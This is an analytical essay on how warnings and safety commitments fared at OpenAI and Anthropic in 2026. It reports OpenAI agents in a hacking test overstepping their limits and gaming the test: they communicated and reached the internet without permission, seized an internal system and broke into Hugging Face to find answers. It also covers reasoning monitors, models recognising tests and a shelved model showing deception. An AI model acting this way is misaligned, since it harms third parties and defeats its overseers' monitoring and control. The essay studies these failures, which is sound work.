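The warning reached the executives, so this was not information filtering. The reported answer was about the schedule and did not dispute the danger, which looks like calculated risk-taking. But the executives may have thought the danger was small. OpenAI had tested the isolated environments in which it ran the models, and an executive who trusted them could sincerely have thought extra monitoring unnecessary. The approaching release date could also have made an executive more willing to trust them. It would help to know whether anyone asked what better monitoring would cost or how long it would take.

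A large company receives many warnings, and journalists look for the ones that came true. Suppose staff send executives 50 serious warnings a year and each has a 2% chance of preceding an accident of the kind it describes. The chance of at least one such accident following a given year's warnings is 64%, so a reporter could often find an ignored email even at a company that handled warnings sensibly. The OpenAI emails deserve more weight than this calculation suggests because they concerned monitoring during tests, where the company later admitted a gap.

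*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) relays further details from the Times story. Employees said that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. Their account does not establish who answered the emails or whether Altman saw them. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took every safety concern seriously, had dedicated channels for reporting concerns, and recognised that it needed to improve faster.

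### Who knew what before the break-in

OpenAI published two accounts of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August 2026, a long technical report and a summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. The dates below come mainly from the technical report, which describes what OpenAI's staff noticed. The "agents" are copies of the models working through tasks on their own.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What people at OpenAI knew |
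|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet, both without permission | An internal team sees examples of both |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Responders trace the activity to agents in a hacking test and see that they are exchanging messages. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal system | Leaders of the response do not know about the messages or grasp what they mean |
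| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs | Leaders consider the problem fixed |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody notices |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in, and OpenAI contacts it as a customer | Nobody connects it with OpenAI's own models |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads investigators to the connection | OpenAI tells Hugging Face on the 20th and the public on the 21st |

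*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it learned whose models were responsible. The agents were trying to cheat on their test by finding the answers. They took some internal data and code, but the damage was limited.

By 5 July at least two groups of staff had seen the agents communicating, but the leaders in charge had not heard about it or did not understand its importance. OpenAI does not suggest that anyone concealed it. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* later explained that the company had first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only afterwards as a case of models pursuing their tasks in unintended ways. How staff classify a problem affects who hears about it and what they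 do. Security teams respond to an intruder by closing the way in and restoring the service, which OpenAI's team did competently in early July. Asking why OpenAI's own models had broken in was a job for alignment researchers.

The decision of 27 June is a different kind of mistake, because the people who made it had seen the activity themselves. The technical report does not explain how the on-call staff reached it. Everybody expects to see hacking in a hacking test, so staff who watch such tests every week may find it hard to tell when an agent has gone too far. The on-call staff may also have thought they lacked the authority to stop an important test. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run, which suggests the old rules were unclear.

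OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its summary that they "should have". The summary is harsher, but it leaves out the alert of 27 June and the decision to continue. Somebody who read only the summary would think that a single team had seen something odd in May, and would not learn that responders had investigated the agents two weeks before the break-in and let them carry on. OpenAI may have left this out just to keep a long story short, but many warnings lose their most important detail that way.

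OpenAI also admitted that the tests that led to the break-in ran without one of its main safeguards, programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans. It already used these programs on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. When it later ran the current version on records of the tests, it found that the program would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This result may slightly overstate how well the program would have worked at the time, since OpenAI had improved its ability to spot such behaviour after seeing what happened. Still, OpenAI's account largely supports the two employees' complaint, if this was the kind of monitoring they meant.

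Outsiders have confirmed much less about the missed warnings than about the break-in. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research to study how the agents behaved. But Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI set the period in scope as 7 to 13 July. The staff's sightings in May and June fell outside that period, so the evidence about them comes from the company. That evidence is more believable because it embarrasses OpenAI, though the company had reason to expect it to come out anyway. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company two days earlier and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. Those documents may eventually show what the executives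 thought, much as lawsuits revealed what tobacco executives thought.

### Dismissals, an essay and a listening device

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published a letter denying misconduct. OpenAI answered that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety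 ahead of the company's short-term interests.

OpenAI fired two safety researchers in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had earlier received a formal warning for sending directors a memo about weak security. The company denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot judge this dispute without seeing what the researchers shared.

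Whoever is right, the dispute can make other staff less willing to speak. In their letter, the three wrote that how OpenAI talked about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" as they used to (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026)). At Nokia, stories about a few angry executives frightened people who had never met them. An OpenAI researcher who does not know which rule the three broke may decide it is safest to tell outside evaluators as little as possible, even if the company would have welcomed what he had to say.

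OpenAI does have secrets to protect, and some of its staff have complained that it guards them badly. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the matter. They said that employees had been warning top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information quite easily. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of planting a recording device in an executive conference room. A spokeswoman said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed that its security programme was working.

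The two sets of complaints conflict, because staff who fear spies want the company to restrict who can see its research, while staff who fear the models want to discuss that research freely with colleagues and outside experts. A company that tightens security for good reasons can therefore make it harder for staff to send warnings.

David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for three and a half years, published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October as he left. He called the company's culture "broken" and argued that AI companies need standards as strict as those for nuclear plants (KFBK News Radio's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026)). He also argued that safety controls fail repeatedly throughout the industry. Coxon was similarly critical of OpenAI and Anthropic. Robinson's long service makes him a better witness than most to how OpenAI works, but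 he had no inside view of its rivals.

### The shelved model and other signs of change

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had shown more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Unwelcome results about a particular product, which outsiders had not seen, reached people with the power to stop it weeks before the planned release. Executives had reportedly put the schedule first in the spring, but this time they acted on the test results.

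The company also slowed its training of new models, pausing one stage for the models it meant to release next and keeping its largest planned run on hold. It moved staff to security and alignment. In August Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that it was "a good time to slow down". Heath reported that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The same month, according to AsiaOne, an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security.

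OpenAI now requires programs to monitor the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, whenever they use tools in the main stage of training or in tests. These programs can page researchers directly, so an alarm no longer depends on somebody choosing to tell a superior. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Unlike NASA on the night before Challenger's launch, OpenAI now puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If the rule had applied on 27 June, the on-call staff might have had to stop the test.

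OpenAI has also appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research at the company until 2021 and later headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He has the expertise to question a reassuring technical briefing. Few company directors could do that, and Nokia's top managers could not. But a director still depends on the information he receives. The 2023 board included people who worried about AI, and it complained that it had not heard the truth. The employees who warned about security did reach the board, and some of them thought it made little difference.

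### Whether the news got through

OpenAI made all of these changes after the break-in became public, except the monitoring of training runs, which began earlier. The changes may show that OpenAI's leaders now hear and act on bad news, or that they were trying to limit the damage to the company's reputation. By September, several states were investigating the company and it was considering a very large sale of shares. Another incident would have seriously hurt its position in both.

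A rough calculation shows why the timing matters. Suppose a company that listens to bad news would shelve a model with results like GPT-6.1 Astra's 80% of the time, whether or not it had just had a scandal, while a company that responds only to public damage would shelve it 70% of the time after a scandal and 10% of the time otherwise. The decision to shelve the model in September is then only 1.14 times as likely from the first kind of company as from the second. If OpenAI had shelved it in the spring, the ratio would have been 8 to 1.

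The two explanations are also compatible. A public failure can make leaders ask new questions, and it gives nervous employees an excuse to answer them. The change may be sincere and still fade, as it did at NASA between the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

Decisions made without outside attention would be better evidence. If OpenAI delayed a release because of an employee's warning in a year with little public scrutiny, or stopped a test over an alert that turned out to be false and didn't blame the person who stopped it, that would be hard to explain as public relations. OpenAI could also publish how often responders pause a run under the 30-minute rule and how often managers overrule them. If responders never pause a run, the models may be behaving well, or the responders may have learned to dismiss every alarm as false.

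The monitoring of training runs from before July is some evidence in OpenAI's favour. The company had spent money on it without a scandal forcing it to, so its leaders were not indifferent to what its models might do. The monitoring had a gap in the tests, which two employees say they pointed out. The reported reply suggests that executives were more willing to use computing power for safety than to accept delays for it.

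### What the law protects

An employee whose managers ignore a warning can take it elsewhere, but may lose his job for doing so. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, gives some protection to employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If an employee shows that his report contributed to his dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

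The law also requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer it accuses of wrongdoing. Like the auditor in the gas heater example, the channel lets warnings bypass the managers in between, but it may be too slow. About 46 days passed between the first sightings at OpenAI in late May and the break-in. If directors receive reports every 91 days and the dates fall at random, a report would have had only about an even chance of reaching them in time.

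The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who saw agents exchanging messages in May might have had good reason for concern but found it hard to argue that the danger was this large. The law protects reports made to officials or inside the company, but not those made to newspapers or outside experts, so it would not protect a researcher who took his worries to METR without permission.

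US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. As introduced, it would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role. They could report dangers to public safety, public health or national security without showing that a catastrophe was possible, as well as security weaknesses that might let somebody steal AI technology. OpenAI's staff had complained about such weaknesses for years. The bill would let people take complaints of retaliation to the Department of Labor and then to court, and would stop employers from making them sign these rights away. It would not protect somebody who went to the press, so even together the two measures would give employees only part of what the "Right to Warn" letter demanded.

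Legal protection mainly helps people who are already willing to speak. It can get an employee his job back but can't restore his colleagues' trust or help him find work at another AI company. It also would not have helped with the alert of 27 June, because staff who thought the test could safely continue had nothing to report.

### How twelve companies' rules compare

California's law also requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. One of the four parts of the score, risk governance, covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them,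 how the board and auditors oversee the work, and whether the company has a culture in which people take risks seriously and speak up about them.

| What the frameworks promise | Scores |
|---|---|
| All 65 criteria | Median 18%, from Cohere at 8% to Anthropic at 34% |
| Risk governance, including risk culture | Median 20% |
| An executive in charge of risk | Median 0%. Anthropic 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25% each |
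| A role for internal audit | Seven of the twelve at 0% |

A company that copied the best rule any of the twelve had on each governance criterion would score 75% on governance. Doing the same for all the criteria would give an overall score of 54%. The low governance scores are therefore harder to excuse than the others. Nobody yet knows how to measure the chance that people lose control of an AI system, but companies have long employed auditors, and other AI developers have already written most of the missing rules.

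The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues point out that companies may do more or less than they promise. OpenAI told the Times that it had channels for reporting concerns, and staff evidently used them, but the two who emailed executives were still unsuccessful. A company with no written rule about speaking up might have managers who listen well. The researchers also chose a demanding standard, adapting their criteria from a risk management framework that several of them had helped to write.

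Most of the companies write that they "may consider" actions such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who would make the final decision. Such vague wording affects regulators, and it also leaves employees with less that they can safely report. If a company promised in its framework to monitor every test of its most capable models, an employee who saw an unmonitored test could report a violation, and California's law would protect him. If the company promised only appropriate monitoring, he would have to argue about what was appropriate or show that a catastrophe was possible.

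## Anthropic and its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It was the first AI company to publish a policy of this kind, and the promise was much more definite than the phrase "as appropriate", which most companies' frameworks use today. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, having never paused training under it. The company gave serious reasons, but the change also made things easier for its business, and it sold shares to the public nine months later.

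### What the company promised in 2023

Anthropic called the document its Responsible Scaling Policy and built it from "if-then" commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined, because nobody yet knew what such powerful models would require.

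The promise to pause followed from this scheme. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or to hold back new ones, whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the relevant level. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the passage, which Hubinger had once quoted to a sceptic, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

The policy also had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research centre GovAI. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic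 failed to correct them.

Anthropic (2026) says that the policy partly worked. The company reports that it developed better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons because it had to meet level 3, and that it activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish such frameworks.

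### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, kept existing safeguards but dropped the company's promise to pause if future ones fell short. It moved protection against theft by hostile states to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. It also removed an early warning level for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

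| New element | What Anthropic undertakes | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety roadmap | Publish goals and grade its own progress | The goals are not hard commitments |
| Risk reports | Assess the overall danger from its models every three to six months, including some unreleased ones | The company writes and approves the reports |
| Outside review | Let at least one independent expert body see the full report and comment publicly | Compulsory only for "highly capable" models, and only if the public version leaves out important information |
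| Conditions tied to competitors | Delay development if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it does not | It must first have clear or strong evidence about those competitors |

Under the new policy, all that remains of the promise to pause is a set of conditions tied to competitors. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that all its close competitors have safeguards it does not yet match. Doubt about what competitors are doing therefore favors continuing, whereas under the old policy doubt about the safeguards was a reason to stop. In a later version, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but did not specify them.

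### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

The company also said that events had not gone as it had hoped. Its danger thresholds had proved vague. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had acted slowly and become more interested in economic competition. One company alone might also be unable to provide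 the strictest safeguards. The research organisation RAND calls its highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible".

Another reason is motivated reasoning itself. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or to halt. If they are right, the promise to pause could have biased the tests it depended on, since a researcher judging a borderline result would have known that finding the threshold had been reached might stop the company.

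Sam Bowman of Anthropic conceded that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". He said that the new commitments still had some force, because outsiders could verify more of them.

### The critics' case

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He says these assurances helped the staff by making it more acceptable to work at Anthropic.

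In 2022, Anthropic employees told another critic, Ruben Bloom, that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. It later did, and staff then cited the scaling policy as the reason to trust the company. Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had never believed in the policy, and asked others to notice how often such cynicism turns out to be right.

Mowshowitz objects to a less obvious change in version 3.0, which allows Anthropic to go first. The old escape clause applied when a competitor was going first, on the theory that Anthropic's own model would then add little danger. If the first model with a certain ability creates a 5% chance of catastrophe, and each similar model after it adds 0.1 percentage points, the first release is 50 times as dangerous as the second. A company that expects a competitor to release such a model next month may think of itself as second, although the competitor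 might have held back.

Williams and Freund also worry that companies which modelled their policies on Anthropic's could now weaken their own promises without publishing risk reports in return.

### Was it motivated reasoning?

Some of the reasons for dropping the promise were already clear in 2023, so it is suspicious that Anthropic found them persuasive only when the promise was about to become expensive. The company says it recognised from the start that it would probably be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone, and the first version of the promise already allowed for the possibility of a reckless competitor. Anthropic hoped that governments would step in by the time those safeguards were needed. That hope was reasonable, but critics were already predicting that competition would erode such promises.

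Wishful thinking may therefore have affected the original promise more than its withdrawal. The company gave up almost nothing by promising in 2023 to pause in some later year, and the promise earned it goodwill. That would have made it easier to believe that governments would act in time.

The new policy clearly suited the business, because a long pause could have let competitors overtake Anthropic. But it would have been more convenient for Anthropic to leave the promise in place, continue to enjoy the credit, and use the escape clause when the time came. Instead it announced the change early and got headlines such as the Wall Street Journal's "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke important promises, but thanks it for saying so in advance. The early announcement is evidence against knowing deception in 2026, though not against self-deception.

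It is less clear what evidence would have persuaded Anthropic to keep the promise. In 2025, when it could not tell whether its models had crossed the danger threshold in biology, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. In 2026 it gave the same kind of uncertainty as a reason for restructuring the policy, because ambiguous results had not persuaded other companies or governments to act. The main difference was how demanding the safeguards were. The company says that it could manage level 3 but might not be able to manage higher levels. Because it says this openly, the decision looks more like calculated risk-taking than motivated reasoning.

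Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and was not at Anthropic when it made the promise. He says he has written down the conditions under which he would favour a unilateral pause. If the company published that document, outsiders could check whether the conditions changed as they came closer to being met. Mowshowitz has promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at significant cost. The training delay that the company reported in November may or may not qualify.

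An adviser with no stake in Anthropic might well have recommended withdrawing the promise. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it, because they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. Even Habryka, who wants Anthropic to stop developing more powerful models, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable".

The same adviser would probably have asked for more in exchange. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have guaranteed minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. They also think that a company that blames a collective problem should have campaigned harder for regulation. If self-interest affected the new policy, the best evidence is that Anthropic didn't make these fairly easy commitments.

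### Nine versions in three years

Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether safety rules change after new evidence or after a competitor's move. This check is possible for Anthropic because its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) logs every revision. The table shows some of the main changes.

| Version | Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Frequent tests left too little time to improve them |
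| 2.1 | March 2025 | No commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Unnecessary complexity |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | They add little to the dangers that level 3 addresses |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Competitors might not pause |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

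Only version 3.0 openly cites competition. Most of the other reasons are practical, so the test does not settle whether these revisions were honest learning or normalisation of deviance. The timing is more suggestive of the latter, because versions 2.1 and 2.2 removed obligations within about two months of Anthropic activating level 3, just as those obligations were starting to have practical effect. Hubinger had cited the first of these obligations as proof that the policy was serious. But the timing is also consistent with honest learning, since people often discover that a rule is badly written only when they have to apply it.

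Some changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

Anthropic had the most trouble with the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it redefined four times between March 2025 and July 2026. The July definition requires progress to be about twice as fast as it would be without AI's contribution, and also twice as fast as in the best extended period before AI contributed much. If AI doubled the speed of research but other factors slowed it back down, the threshold would not be met. The company says it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and that steady progress would not be a sign of this.

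That reason is coherent, but the definition took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for a risk report in which the company had to state whether it had crossed the threshold.

### Writing the case for one's own safety

A risk report is a kind of safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Letting a company write its own is risky because, as Kunda argued, people tend to believe what they want to believe when they can make a plausible case for it. The people who write a safety case have the job of making such a case, and they know which conclusion would let their colleagues release the model.

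Anthropic takes some precautions. Separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses, and the company has promised to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. The chief executive and the official responsible for the scaling policy normally make the final decision.

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how such an argument works. It claims, among other things, that the models are very unlikely to have severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment. Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the current models' training, and tests of their behavior. It says each argument shows only that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, provided that they do not all share a weakness.

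Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. Four independent arguments each make danger three times less likely, so the odds fall to

1/4 × (1/3)⁴ = 1/324

which is a probability of 0.3%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all four arguments are worthless for the same reason, for example because the model can tell when someone is testing it. A dangerous model would then have an 11.1% chance of passing all four checks instead of 1.2%, and the probability of danger would be 2.7%, about nine times higher. Anthropic itself lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it thinks among the limitations of its analysis.

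*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, proposes a way to expose such problems. It adapts a method from safety engineering in which analysts look for "defeaters", or reasons a step in a safety argument might be wrong, and either answer them or record them as remaining doubts. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to quantify confidence reliably, but trying to do so helped them improve the argument. They also propose ways to show executives how confident the analysts are, so that summaries do not leave out the doubts.

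The method makes self-deception harder but does not prevent it, because the company still decides which doubts to investigate and when it has answered them. Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review might catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it should not reassure anyone about hidden misalignment, since a misaligned model could dishonestly approve the argument.

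### What METR found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety cases, beginning with a pilot on the risk of sabotage by AI (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported the February risk report's conclusion about automated research. METR criticised Anthropic's reliance on an internal survey and thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully replacing researchers. The survey covered only 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. If one employee in ten had seen signs of a dangerous acceleration, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

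In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News reports such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

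METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it said Anthropic might already have crossed its warning threshold at the time.

The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would not have guessed that the figure was so close to the threshold. The warning lost its most important detail between two versions of the same report, much as warnings do when they pass through several managers. Someone may have removed the detail to make the company look further from the threshold, or just to shorten the sentence.

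Anthropic's underestimate of the acceleration may also have been an honest mistake. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that METR's team had not expected a large speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If outsiders with no product to defend guessed lower than Anthropic did, Anthropic's low guess is weak evidence of bias.

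The August report also raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", bad news that the company could probably have kept to itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure, a gap in the level 3 safeguards from May 2025 to April 2026. In February, during that gap, the company had named the activation of level 3 as one of its policy's successes. If nobody had noticed the gap by then, this was an honest mistake, but it shows that a company's confidence in its own safeguards is weak evidence that they work. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports and is grateful for them, as long as the company is not leaving out the worst.

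### Redacted evidence

METR published a longer assessment of Anthropic's research on the same day as its November review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks on the project, held about 15 interviews, examined internal data and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

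Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. According to Brinsa, METR did not endorse the company's reasoning and said readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

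A company sincerely worried about a race should not publish instructions for speeding up AI research, but one that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would make the same redactions and could give the same reason. METR saw the evidence and was free to share its main conclusions and to say when a redaction mattered, so Anthropic could not easily have used the redactions to hide a frightening result.

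Anthropic had even more control over an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions. A veto still makes favourable reviews less convincing, because readers never see the ones that a company has blocked. METR's published criticisms show that Anthropic allows at least some criticism to be published. METR also needs access to AI companies to do its work, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them even when it takes no money.

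### Meeting the threshold

On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing for its coming share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already read METR's report and the scaling policy and thought the threshold appeared to have been met.

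Anthropic may have changed its mind because of new results in the autumn. But METR's report had also made the August position harder to defend, and companies that mislead investors in a securities filing can be sued. Since July at the latest, the policy had counted expected as well as observed progress, so the company could have declared the threshold met as soon as it expected the acceleration. Its internal forecasts, some of which METR saw, would show when it first expected this.

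Meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to stop. It required outside review of heavily redacted risk reports on such models, and the conditions about competitors then applied. If Anthropic had clear evidence that nobody else would soon have an equally capable model, it had to delay until it could make a strong case for safety or lost its lead.

This sequence is a small test of the claim that the old promise discouraged honesty. If fear of a pause was the main reason not to admit that a threshold had been met, the company should have found it easier to admit this under version 3.0. It made such an admission in November, which fits the claim, but its reassuring wording in August suggests that other pressures remained.

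### Pressure from the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company warned in its prospectus, the document that describes it to potential investors, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few companies say anything like this about their own industry. But a prospectus is supposed to list the risks, and investors can sue if one is left out, so the warning is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe than statements they made before they had investors who might sue.

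The flotation makes any future pause more expensive. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the market valued the company at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, and that by 28 November its value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, a delay that lowered the shares by 5% would cost their owners about $50 billion. But a public company is legally required to disclose important facts. Anthropic made its announcement about the threshold in a filing for investors, whereas a private company might have waited for its next risk report.

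Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. The company has since grown to more than 5,000 employees, and three former employees and two other people familiar with it told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture. Five sources are few, but their account is plausible because a company that hires thousands of people quickly will have trouble finding enough who share its founders' reasons for joining.

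Some former allies outside the company are harsher. On the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered at its headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that autonomously build more powerful ones. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and was trying to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

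Growth has also weakened one of the company's internal checks. In version 3.0 Anthropic noted that many employees would see the complete risk reports and could object if the public version left out something important. Since July 2026 it has had to show the complete version to only 200 people, about 4% of its staff of 5,000, although the rest of its regular staff still receive a version with minimal redactions. The August report came out five weeks after that change.
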